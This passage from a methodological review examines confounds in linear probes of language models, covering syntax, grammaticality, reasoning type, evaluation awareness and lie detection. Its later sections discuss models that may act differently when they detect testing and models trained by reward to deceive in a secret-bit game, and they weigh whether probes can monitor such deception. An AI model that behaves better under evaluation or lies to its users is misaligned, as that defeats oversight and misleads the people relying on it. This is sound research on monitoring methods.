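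The case that these models encode difficulty is therefore much weaker. The evidence for Qwen is particularly hard to interpret because its probe did worst under the three controls and best on MATH. Qwen's entropy had a correlation of 0.60 with difficulty, far higher than Llama's, and the MATH test did not control for entropy, so Qwen's probe may largely be measuring the model's uncertainty.

### Guessing grammar from meaning

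Linguists often describe a sentence's structure as a dependency tree, in which links connect each word to the word it depends on. In "The girl drank cold coffee", "girl" and "coffee" are linked to "drank", and "cold" is linked to "coffee". The syntactic distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, which is three for "girl" and "cold". In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the structural probe, which learns a linear transformation of the hidden states so that the squared distance between two words' transformed vectors approximates their syntactic distance. Joining the closest words then gives a predicted tree.

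A probe could get many of these links right without using grammar. If "drank" and "coffee" occur in the same sentence, they are probably linked, because people drink coffee. Hidden states contain a lot of information about which words go together, so a probe trained on ordinary sentences may learn to rely on it.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with nonsense words. They took ordinary sentences with known trees and replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words wherever they had a suitable one. The replacements kept the grammatical endings, so "The girl poured the drinks" might become "The strell plimmed the vunks". The tree is the same, but the meanings of the words no longer help. They trained two kinds of probe on hidden states from BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, using only ordinary sentences, and tested them on both versions.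 A probe that used only syntax should have done equally well on each.

Every probe did worse on the nonsense text. For one kind, which learns to predict the whole tree, the share of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points. It still did better than the baselines, and scored 20.4 points higher with BERT than with word vectors that contain no information about the surrounding words.

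The results for the structural probe were worse. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored it by the rank correlation between predicted and true distances, and compared it with a baseline that predicts the most typical tree for each sentence length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell by 77%, from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

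These crude baselines do well partly because the task ignores the direction and type of each link. Without that information, five words can form only 125 different trees, and some are much more common than others. Including directions and the 36 link types in the data would raise the number of possible trees to just over a billion.

In 2021, researchers often cited probing results as evidence that models such as BERT encode a large amount of syntax. The results with nonsense words weakened that claim but didn't refute it. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell did not conclude that the models lacked syntax, because the probes might have failed as a result of being trained on ordinary sentences. They had too few invented words to run a fairer test, in which the probes would be trained on nonsense as well as tested on it.

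The drop may also overstate the probes' reliance on meaning, because meaning sometimes determines the correct tree. In "She ate pizza with a fork", the last phrase belongs with "ate", but in "She ate pizza with olives" it belongs with "pizza". If nonsense words replace "ate", "pizza" and "fork", even a perfect reader can't tell which structure is right, yet only the original sentence's tree counts as correct.

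### Grammar and distance between words

Researchers can also test syntax probes with real words, by building sentences in which grammar conflicts with a simpler cue. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) did this for the structural probe and an extension that also predicts the direction and type of each link between words. They trained both probes on hidden states from Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT for ordinary sentences, then tested them on ordinary sentences and 80,000 artificial ones.

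Probes recovered links between surprising words about as well as links between expected ones. This is compatible with the nonsense-word result, because a surprising word can still have a familiar meaning. "Coffee" may be unexpected in a story and still obviously go with "drank". The finding therefore counts against word predictability as a confound, but not against word meaning.

The number of words between the two linked words mattered much more. In "The mouse quickly and silently moves", the adverbs separate the subject from its verb without adding another noun. Separating the linked words by three words reduced accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In "The mouse by the cat moves", "cat" is next to the verb, and the probe produced more wrong trees than right ones, often linking "moves" to both animals. It made this mistake more often when the nouns were both singular or both plural,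 so the verb's form fitted either.

Accuracy also fell for links deeper in the tree, even in sentences that kept subject and verb equally close at every depth. When depth and distance conflicted, distance affected accuracy more. In "The mouse that the cat chases moves", the probes were better at finding the link between "cat" and "chases" than the one between "mouse" and "moves", even though it is deeper, because "cat" and "chases" are adjacent.

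Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the probes may have learned this bias from their training sentences, where most linked words are next to each other. A probe whose score mixes syntax with how close the words are can do very well on such sentences. They also consider it possible that the models store trees in a form that a linear probe can't recover, or that the models represent these sentences badly.

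The probes still did far better than a baseline that used only distance, so this result too is consistent with the claim that hidden states contain information about syntax. But a structural probe does not isolate syntax, because its output also depends on word meaning and on how far apart the words are.

### Repeated words in edge-probing data

Confounds can also make a network look less informative than it is. In edge probing, a classifier receives the hidden states of one or two words or phrases, without the rest of the sentence, and predicts a property such as part of speech or the type of grammatical link. Researchers often compare a trained network with an untrained copy with random weights. The untrained copy sometimes did almost as well, and critics inferred that the classifier was learning the task by itself.

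Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 of the data sets and found that many test items also appeared in the training data. A classifier can often get these items right by remembering the words, even if the network is untrained, as with Hewitt and Liang's random tags. They removed the test items that a classifier could answer by exact memorisation and scored the same probes again. The table gives results for four of the data sets, using BERT and a classifier with one hidden layer. The accuracies on all items are calculated from the reported percentage drops.

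| Task (data set) | Items removed | All items, trained / untrained | Remaining items, trained / untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (Penn Treebank) | 97% | 97% / 83% | 84% / 49% |
| Names (CoNLL 2003) | 87% | 97% / 85% | 87% / 57% |
| Type of link (English Web Treebank) | 38% | 86% / 58% | 81% / 42% |
| Whether two words are linked (Penn Treebank) | 68% | 90% / 82% | 87% / 80% |

In the first three tasks, both networks did worse on the remaining items, but the untrained one's performance fell far more. For part of speech, the trained network's lead grew from 14 points to 35. This strengthened the claim that training gives hidden states useful linguistic information, because the repeated words had obscured much of the difference between the networks.

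The trained network's lead over the untrained one did not grow in the task of deciding whether two words are linked, which is the closest of the four tasks to structural probing. With a linear probe, the trained network scored 64% and the untrained one 63%. But that probe received the average of the two words' hidden states, so its score was the sum of a separate score for each word. Such a probe can't represent whether two particular words are linked, whatever the network has encoded.

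Removing the repeated items also doesn't show that the remaining accuracy comes from grammar. A trained network may give an unfamiliar city a hidden state similar to those of familiar cities, which would let a probe label it correctly from its meaning.

### Grammatical but improbable sentences

A language model estimates the probability of each token given the tokens before it, and the product of these estimates is the probability of the whole sentence. Most published text is grammatical, so ungrammatical sentences tend to be improbable. But an ungrammatical sentence can be more probable than a grammatical one. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The key to the cabinets are on the table". People often make this mistake, so the sentence is probably more likely to occur than many grammatical sentences with unusual,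 complicated meanings.

Some linguists argue that language models don't distinguish grammaticality from probability. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell newspaper and book sentences from copies damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. This damage makes sentences both ungrammatical and improbable, so the training data strongly confound the two. They then tested the probe on sets of human-judged sentences with subtler errors.

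The probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical English sentences better than the models' own probabilities did, but probability did better on pairs of grammatical sentences in which one made more sense than the other. A probe that read only sentence probability would have matched probability in both tests, because it would rank sentences the same way. The opposite results are good evidence that the probe measures something else.

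The English probe also worked to some extent in other languages. With Gemma 2 9B, its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.83 in Swedish, Dutch, Italian, Russian, Japanese and Chinese, compared with 0.47 to 0.66 for probability. But probability was more accurate than the probe at choosing between two nearly identical Dutch sentences, in all four models tested. The sentences in such a pair have almost the same words and length, so most of the factors that make probability a poor guide to grammaticality cancel out.

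Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, separated grammaticality from probability more directly. They studied 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Their probe was the difference between the average hidden states of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In their third experiment, they reversed the usual relation between grammaticality and probability in the training sentences. The test sentences came from a different data set, in which grammatical sentences were still more probable on average.

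| Training condition | Grammatical sentences | Ungrammatical sentences | Test accuracy if the probe reads probability | Test accuracy if it reads grammaticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Any | Any | Above chance | Above chance |
| Favour | Most probable 20% | Least probable 20% | Same or higher | Unchanged |
| Counter | Least probable 20% | Most probable 20% | Chance or below | Unchanged |

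A probe for probability should score below chance in the Counter condition, not at chance as Li and Kim predicted. In training, it would learn that improbable sentences are grammatical, so in testing it would tend to choose the wrong label. The kind of probe they used makes the test stricter because it cannot discount a nuisance variable. Any average difference between the hidden states of probable and improbable sentences becomes part of the probe's weights.

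Accuracy hardly changed. The largest drop in any model under the Counter condition was 3.19 percentage points, and in one model accuracy rose by 6.12 points. Under the Favour condition, the changes ranged from a drop of 2.61 points to a rise of 1.53, so strengthening the confound barely helped the probes. The test could easily have refuted the claim that models represent grammaticality separately from sentence probability, but it did not.

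These probes detect a fairly weak representation, though. In the five models with the strongest results, the successful probes averaged only 66.6% accuracy on English, where guessing would get 50%. A loss of 3 points from that margin of about 17 is small but not negligible. The Counter condition also made more probes fail in the smallest models, where the claim is less secure.

The experiment also controls only for the probability of the whole sentence. In the example about the key, only "are" is surprising. A probe that detected a single very surprising word could label the sentence as ungrammatical even though the sentence as a whole is fairly probable, so it might pass the Counter test. In another of Li and Kim's experiments, probes worked at the word where a sentence became ungrammatical but not at the word before it. This result is consistent with probes that detect ungrammaticality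 and with probes that detect a surprising word. Choosing the training sentences by their most surprising word, instead of their total probability, would help to tell these explanations apart.

Li and Kim also tested whether the probes were detecting general oddness. They used grammatical and ungrammatical versions of both sensible sentences and senseless ones, such as one in which a sandwich eats a lawyer. Probes trained on the sensible sentences were only 1.06 points less accurate on the senseless ones, on average across models. When applied to differences in plausibility, truth or vividness, 11.2% of grammaticality probes succeeded, compared with 55.9% when applied to other kinds of grammatical error. Li and Kim conclude that the probes measure a mixture in which grammaticality is the larger part. Subtracting the directions for plausibility, truth and vividness from the probes barely changed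 their accuracy, whereas subtracting the average direction of other grammaticality probes removed their ability to detect errors.

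## Prompt format in probes for reasoning type and evaluation awareness

Two problems that differ only in the kind of reasoning they need are harder to write than two sentences that differ only in grammar, so researchers usually draw each kind of problem from a different benchmark (a published set of test questions). Every benchmark has its own layout and subject matter, so a probe may learn to recognise the benchmark rather than the kind of reasoning. Probes for evaluation awareness (a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it) have the same weakness, because test questions rarely look like ordinary requests.

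### Three kinds of reasoning from three benchmarks

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, copied the usual design to see what it could establish. They gave 250 problems from each of three benchmarks to Qwen3-14B, a 40-layer model, and labelled each problem by its benchmark.

| Benchmark | Label | Typical layout |
|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | Deductive (apply a rule to reach a necessary conclusion) | Passage, question, four options |
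| ARC-Challenge | Inductive (generalise from observed patterns) | Science question, four options |
| αNLI | Abductive (choose the best explanation) | Two observations, two options |

A linear probe on the hidden state of the prompt's last token was near chance in the early layers and reached 100% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the three classes) at layer 32. The low early accuracy is unsurprising because every prompt ended with the same words, so the last token's state could reflect the problem only after several layers had passed it information from earlier tokens.

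Someone who knew nothing about logic could also do very well on these labels by calling a problem abductive if it has two options, deductive if it has four options and a passage, and inductive otherwise. Each reasoning type comes from its own source, so the probe's success can't show whether it detects the reasoning type or the source.

### Why the permutation test passed

The probe also passed a permutation test. Sahoo and colleagues shuffled the labels among the problems 5,000 times and compared accuracy on the shuffled labels with accuracy on the real ones. They found p < 0.0002, about the lowest value that 5,000 shuffles allow.

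A permutation test rules out chance as the explanation for a probe's accuracy, but not a confound. Shuffling the labels breaks their relation to prompt layout as well as any relation to reasoning type, so a probe that uses only layout passes as easily as one that detects reasoning type. Control tasks with random labels have the same limitation.

A stricter test shuffles labels only among items that share a value of the nuisance variable, as the chain-of-thought study did with positions. This doesn't help here because all 250 problems from a benchmark have the same label, so shuffling within a benchmark changes nothing and p is always 1.

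### What disappeared with the format

Sahoo and colleagues used four checks to test whether format explained the probe's accuracy. They trained a probe to predict the source benchmark, and it also scored 100%. This result was guaranteed because the source labels and the reasoning labels group the examples identically.

They then predicted reasoning type from the number of options alone and report 33.3% accuracy, which is chance, but they take this as confirmation that option count is an easy cue. Option count can predict better than that. Two options always mean "abductive", so a rule that labels two-option problems abductive and four-option problems deductive would be right two thirds of the time. For the third check, they kept only the four-option problems from LogiQA and ARC. The probe was still nearly perfect, so it must have used something besides option count, such as vocabulary, the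 presence of a passage, or reasoning type itself.

For their main check, Sahoo and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted the hidden states from the source benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the predictions and retrained the probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 100% to about 33.5%, and they conclude that format explains the entire separation.

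The regression can't support that conclusion because subtracting everything that depends on the source also subtracts everything that depends on reasoning type, as with the pictures and categories in the EEG study. Accuracy would therefore fall to chance whether the hidden states encoded reasoning type or only layout. Sahoo and colleagues list as a limitation that including the source in the regression may remove genuine signal. They leave a version that removes only option count and response length to future work.

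They also looked for signs of different reasoning in the model's written answers by assigning each answer to the reasoning type whose description it matched most closely. This gave the intended type 42.5% of the time, against 33.3% by chance, and they interpret the result as evidence that the model uses a largely uniform strategy. But with several hundred answers, 42.5% is about five standard errors above chance, so the answers do differ somewhat by type, although they may differ in subject matter rather than reasoning.

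### Steering with few problems

The last test looked for a causal effect by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's hidden states while it writes an answer. Sahoo and colleagues took up to 15 problems that the model had got wrong and steered it from the average state of one reasoning type towards that of another. The model then answered 40.0% of them correctly. With random vectors of the same size, it averaged 31.7%. Five of the twenty random vectors did at least as well as the real one, so p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286.

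Comparing with random vectors is good practice because it shows how often any disturbance of that size turns a wrong answer into a right one. But the test had little chance of finding an effect. With 15 problems, the gap between 40.0% and 31.7% is little more than one problem, and the real vector had to outperform all twenty random ones to reach p < 0.05. Sahoo and colleagues also tested adding two vectors for different reasoning types at once. The model's output became incoherent every time, but this also happened with pairs of random vectors, so the disturbance was probably too large for the test to show anything about direction.

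Even in a larger experiment, a null result from steering would be ambiguous. A model might represent reasoning type accurately but get problems wrong for other reasons, and then steering would not raise accuracy. Sahoo and colleagues have shown that a perfect score on this common design is not evidence that a model represents reasoning types. Their title goes further, with the untested claim that the probe detects format instead. That claim could be tested, as they also propose, by using different types of problem from a single benchmark with a uniform layout.

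### Crossing context with format

Evaluation awareness matters because test results are misleading if a model behaves better in tests than in use. Earlier researchers looked for it by training probes to distinguish benchmark questions from chat messages. Such a probe may detect only the format of benchmark questions, and not whether the model recognizes that it is being tested.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used a crossed design with four kinds of prompt to separate context (whether the prompt tests the model or asks for help) from format (whether it follows a rigid template or is free-form).

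| | Evaluation context | Deployment context |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT messages that DeepSeek-V3 rewrote as test questions |
| Casual format | Opening lines of dialogues from MuTual | Opening messages from ShareGPT |

The benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K test general knowledge, science and school maths, respectively. ShareGPT is a collection of conversations between people and a chatbot, and MuTual tests reasoning about dialogue. Only some chat messages make sense as test questions, so DeepSeek-V3 first sorted the messages by the reasoning they required, then rewrote the suitable ones.

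The standard probe was trained on only two of the cells, benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, as in earlier work. Devbunova matched these two sets by length, with 1,076 prompts in each. The paired probe was trained to detect context using all four cells. Both probes used the last token's hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24, and the pattern expected from a probe that detected each factor perfectly.

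| Probe | Benchmark, evaluation | Casual, evaluation | Casual, deployment | Benchmark, deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Reads only format | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Reads only context | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At every layer reported, the standard probe's results almost perfectly match the pattern expected of a probe that detects format. The probe relied on the template rather than on a formal tone. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote chat messages in a formal, academic style but kept them free-form, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluations.

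The paired probe matches the pattern for context. Devbunova takes this as a sign that a probe can find a context signal once the training data separate the two factors. That interpretation depends on how comparable the cells are.

### New differences from filling the cells

Rewriting a text to fill a cell can change more than its format. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes added answers to the questions it wrote, for example by filling in an "Answer:" field. The standard probe classified 55–70% of the rewritten multiple-choice questions as evaluations before Devbunova removed these additions, and 94–95% afterwards. The added answers had hidden part of the format effect, but another artefact could as easily have exaggerated it.

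The paired probe is more exposed to such artefacts because, within each format, evaluation and deployment prompts still come from different sources. Among the benchmark-style prompts, people wrote the evaluation questions and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the deployment ones. Among the casual prompts, the evaluation lines come from MuTual and the deployment messages from ShareGPT. A probe could therefore succeed by recognising the four sources and learning which label goes with each. Devbunova tested the paired probe on a random fifth of the same data, drawn from the same sources as the training set.

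Length may also have become a confound again, although the original comparison had controlled for it. The rewritten questions were slightly longer than the real benchmark questions, and the MuTual lines were shorter than the chat messages, so evaluation prompts were shorter in both formats.

Training a probe on a meaningless grouping would show how much it can achieve by recognising sources. One could train it to separate benchmark questions and ShareGPT messages from MuTual lines and rewritten questions, a division that matches neither context nor format. If accuracy stayed near 100%, the paired probe's score would be weak evidence that it detects context. Kilgallen and colleagues used arbitrary groups of pictures for the same purpose.

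Devbunova also applied both probes to 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks that test whether models comply with harmful requests. Neither probe classified any of them as an evaluation. Like the MuTual lines, which the paired probe had labelled perfectly, these prompts are free-form but come from tests. The paired probe's failure on them is easier to explain if it had learned to recognize its four sources than if it had learned a general signal for evaluation context.

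### When format is a reason to suspect a test

The labels are also questionable. An opening line of dialogue contains nothing that marks it as a test, so the standard probe's 0% on MuTual is hardly an error. But a person asked without context to choose among options A to D would reasonably suspect a test. If a model makes the same inference, its belief that it is being tested will depend on format, and a probe that accurately measures this belief will produce the same results as the standard probe. Format is then part of the process being studied, as response time can be in a study of conflict.

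Asking models directly gives some support to this reading. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked open models whether the prompts in Devbunova's four cells were evaluations. The best AUROC was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.676 on ordinary transcripts but 0.508 on these prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B, the model Devbunova probed, scored 0.644 and 0.491. Several models correctly classified more than 90% of the real benchmark questions but almost none of the rewritten chat messages, so they too judged by format.

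Larger models may rely on other cues. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models to explain such judgements. Formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons given by models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, but about 60% of those given by models with around 12 billion. The finding relies on the models' own explanations, which may not reflect how they reached their answers.

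A researcher can keep the task fixed and change only its stated purpose to separate a model's belief that it is being tested from the prompt layout that triggers that belief. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe built this way from 16 pairs of prompts. Each pair presents the same task once as a user's request and once as an evaluation, with style, length and topic matched. Matching avoids the differences introduced by rewriting a chat message as an exam question. However, the evaluation prompts still contain words that announce the test, such as "benchmark", so the probe may detect the vocabulary of testing instead of a belief about being tested. The researcher also still chooses the wording.

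### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured how much a probe's direction depends on the prompt. He wrote six introductions that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs, which he calls wrappers. The task itself was identical down to the byte. For each wrapper, the probe's direction was the difference between the average hidden states under its two introductions.

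He compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two directions from the same wrapper but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, so the choice of tasks made almost no difference. The cosine between directions from different wrappers averaged only 0.375.

Noël attributes 27.3% of the variance in the directions to a component common to all wrappers, 39.9% to the particular evaluation introduction and 31.5% to the particular deployment introduction. These shares imply a cosine of about 0.27 between directions from wrappers that share neither introduction. The reported average is higher because it includes pairs that share one. The common component might represent evaluation, but it is the smallest of the three. The rest of the variance reflects whatever else an introduction mentions, such as human supervisors, a production server or a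 private chat.

The effect on published conclusions is large, because researchers have used such probes to study whether bigger models are more aware of being tested. They usually score a probe by the greatest distance between its AUROC and 0.5 at any layer, so a score of 0.2 means an AUROC of 0.7 or 0.3. The table shows this score for four sizes of Qwen2.5, using one evaluation introduction (a trial monitored by an oversight team) and three deployment introductions.

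| Deployment introduction | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model behind an app's production server | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who chose the first introduction would report that awareness grows with size, while one who chose the last would report that it shrinks. Over all 36 wrappers, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative. Two published studies report correlations with opposite signs, and both fall within Noël's range.

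Four models are very few for a correlation, so these values could be noise. To check this, Noël calculated each wrapper's trend separately on two halves of the test items. The two sets of trends had a correlation of 0.874 after adjusting for the smaller samples, so the trends are stable for a given wrapper, at least on these models. In two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, the correlations were also positive for some wrappers and negative for others. In all three families most correlations were positive, up to 83% in one, so a modest rise with size remains possible.

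Among the Qwen2.5 models, differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the score. Adding test items would hardly help, because the models' ranking changes with the wrapper. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison needs about nine wrappers, assuming differences between models as large as the published ones.

### A test set that gives away the labels

The test items in these studies have their own confound. They are 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, in which the evaluation items are artificial multiple-choice questions and the deployment items are real users' requests. Noël trained a classifier on word counts alone, and it separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" indicated one class and words such as "write" indicated the other. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of only 0.595.

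When two classes differ this much, their hidden states differ along many directions, so even an arbitrary direction will separate them to some extent. Choosing the best layer raises the score further. To measure this effect, Noël took the pairs of training prompts from one published study and reversed the labels of randomly chosen pairs, so that the resulting direction had no consistent relation to evaluation. These meaningless directions averaged between 70% and 116% of the published scores. For Qwen2.5 7B, the published score was 0.190, while meaningless directions averaged 0.220 or 0.203, depending on the prompt format.

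This control can expose a confound that the permutation test in the reasoning study could not. Noël shuffled only the labels that defined the direction and kept the real labels on the test items. Any cues to the label in the test items' wording therefore still raised the score.

Nayan and colleagues trained probes on the original prompts from the same test set and applied them to paraphrased versions. AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above, even though the paraphrases cut Gemma 2 9B's own accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%. They conclude that the models' internal representation of evaluation doesn't depend on format. But the probes may have relied on subject matter, which differs between artificial questions and users' requests and which a paraphrase is meant to preserve.

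### The best classifier without the model

Noël's word counts are a simple form of the baseline that Braun requires for studies of training-data contamination. Braun's version combines short character sequences, simple measurements such as length and the share of digits, the average of the tokens' initial vectors (before the model processes them in context), and the probabilities that an unrelated language model assigns to the text. None of these features depends on whether the model under study has memorised anything.

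On WikiMIA, where the two sets of texts date from different periods, this classifier reached about 85.5% accuracy. On texts from the training and validation parts of the Pile, a large public training corpus, it scored between 49.0% and 52.1%, where guessing gives 50%. Braun requires a score near chance before testing. If the texts alone don't show which set an item belongs to, the probe has no visible surface difference to use, so a permutation test becomes informative about the model. WikiMIA fails this condition, so Braun's protocol yields no result for it. The three reasoning benchmarks would surely fail it too.

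Random assignment satisfies the condition best. In one public experiment, researchers put a random subset of a benchmark's questions into a model's training data and left out the rest. Braun's classifier scored 50.8–51.5% on that split. Unlike a crossed design, randomisation also tends to balance nuisance variables that nobody thought of. A researcher can randomly assign a question to the training data or a wrapper to a task, but can't randomly assign a reasoning type to a finished problem.

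Braun shows that subtracting an above-chance baseline from the probe's accuracy can fail badly as a correction. Suppose a word count predicts the politeness of the emails with 90% accuracy, and a researcher adds a thousand irrelevant features to the baseline. With only 200 emails to learn from, the baseline's accuracy may drop to 80%. A probe that measures only length would then appear to beat the baseline by 10 points. In simulations without contamination, a test based on the subtracted score wrongly reported contamination 3% of the time with 96 baseline features and 98.8% of the time with 1,200.

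Braun instead compares the probe's accuracy across layers, which cancels out the baseline because it is the same at every layer. Surface differences may still be easier to read at some layers than at others. In two models tested on WikiMIA, their readability varied by 12.6 and 29.1 points. To correct for this, Braun splits texts the model has not seen into two groups with different surface features, measures how well a probe separates them at each layer, and subtracts the result.

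This correction was noisy. On the randomly assigned questions, one of four tests initially gave p = 0.0075, which would normally count as evidence of contamination. But the correction varied more with how Braun divided the unseen texts than the probe's result varied under shuffled labels. Accounting for this raised p to 0.0745. None of the tests detected contamination, even for a model trained on the questions 50 times, so the method may not be sensitive enough to find it.

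## Truth, instructions and surface style in probes for lying

A common definition of a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Researchers can't observe a model's beliefs directly, so they train lie probes on texts that differ in something they can control, such as whether a statement is true or whether the prompt asks for a lie. These properties usually occur together, but the table shows how one can occur without another.

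| Case | Statement is false | Model holds it false | Prompt asks for deception | Model intends to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Yes | No | No | No |
| Lie on instruction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Presumably |
| Correct answer despite an instruction to lie | No | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Lie to please the user | Yes | Yes | No | Presumably |
| Sarcastic remark | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| True but misleading remark | No | No | No | Yes |

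Any of these texts may also sound evasive or theatrical, which is another property a probe could detect. Researchers also need a working definition of what a model "holds false". In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) put each question to the model five times in its ordinary role as a helpful assistant. They count an answer as the model's default belief if the model gives it consistently when it has no reason to lie.

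### True statements and their negations

The first probes in this line of work were for truth. Around 2023, several groups ran simple true and false statements through language models and found that linear probes could tell the true ones from the false ones. Later researchers applied the same idea to false statements that the model generates itself.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) recounts an early failure, in which Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes published by Azaria and Mitchell misclassified negated versions of their own training statements. A confound could produce this result. A probe trained only on affirmative statements, such as "Paris is in France", may learn to detect whether the two names belong together instead of whether the statement is true. It would then score the false statement "Paris is not in France" above the true statement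 "Paris is not in Japan".

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found in 2024 that a direction learned from affirmative statements alone mixes a component that tracks truth in both affirmative and negated statements with one that reverses under negation. Training on both kinds of statement separated the two components.

Other researchers tried to find truth without labels, by searching for a direction that classifies a statement and its negation consistently. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that such a search can find another prominent feature of the text instead. Many properties besides truth satisfy the consistency condition, so the search favors truth only if truth happens to be the most salient of them.

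### A probe trained only on honest answers

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a similar confound in a game where it is exact. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change at random from trial to trial, so a probe can't succeed by predicting a particular letter.

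| User | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe on ally trials, where the model answers honestly. On these trials, the secret bit always matches the required answer, so a probe trained to predict the required answer would have the same weights. If the model makes no mistakes, its actual answer always matches them too.

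On rival trials, the required answer is always the opposite of the secret bit, so a probe with an AUROC of A for the secret bit has an AUROC of 1 − A for the required answer. A probe that perfectly predicts the required answer will therefore have an AUROC of 0 as a truth probe, even if the hidden state still contains the truth.

Jayabahu compared probes trained on ally trials with probes trained to predict the secret bit on both ally and rival trials. The AUROCs below measure how well the probes predict the secret bit on new rival trials, at the models' final layers. "Rewarded" models learned to deceive rivals through reinforcement learning, while the "instructed" model was only prompted to.

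| Model | Rival trials with a false answer | Probe trained on allies | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, rewarded (average of three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instructed | 80% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded, same answer to every rival | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B, rewarded, same answer to every rival | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

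The last column shows that the model has not completely stopped representing the truth. Someone who saw only the score of 0.006 might conclude that it had, or that it had learned to hide the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of trial also can't be using a weighted sum of the required answer and the user's role, a × answer + c × role, because a would have to be positive to rank the bit correctly for allies and negative to rank it correctly for rivals. The probe must use some other feature that carries the bit itself.

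Aliased labels allow a probe to invert but don't force it to. The last two models had learned to give every rival the same answer, which is false about half the time, and their ally-trained probes still ranked the secret bit fairly well. Inversion also depends on the layer. In Gemma, the ally-trained probe read the truth correctly in the middle layers and reversed only in the later ones. Mallen and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2024, in which middle-layer probes usually gave the correct answer and later ones sometimes followed the model's output.

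The comparison has two weaknesses. Probes trained on both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples, so separating the labels may not account for the whole gain. The prompt also states the secret bit, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of the prompt. To test for copying, Jayabahu made the bit depend on a comparison, such as which of two queues was longer. The probe trained on both contexts stayed at chance through layer 16 of Gemma and reached 1.000 only later. It could read a stated bit by layer 4, so the delay is good evidence against simple copying. But the models lied less reliably in this version, and no model trained by reward learned to lie only to rivals.

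A related mistake is to train a new probe for each condition and attribute differences in the probes' scores to the model. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals and, for each wording, trained a probe on ally trials only. These probes' AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single fixed probe, trained under another wording, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same trials. For one wording, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, although both were perfect on the honest answers in ally trials.

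Other researchers have reported below-chance scores for deception probes, including an AUROC of 0.374 that Natarajan and colleagues found on one benchmark. Jayabahu argues that such scores alone don't show that a model has lost or hidden the truth, but doesn't claim that aliasing explains them. The remedy requires labelled lies, which a researcher may not have for a model that nobody has yet caught lying.

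### Told to deceive, or lied

The most common lie probes are trained on pairs of instructions. In the version Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025, a prompt tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. The researchers insert the same true fact as the model's response in both cases. Each example is labeled by its instruction, so the probe learns to predict whether the prompt asked for deception. The researchers leave out the last five tokens of each fact so that the probe can't detect whether the completed statement is true.

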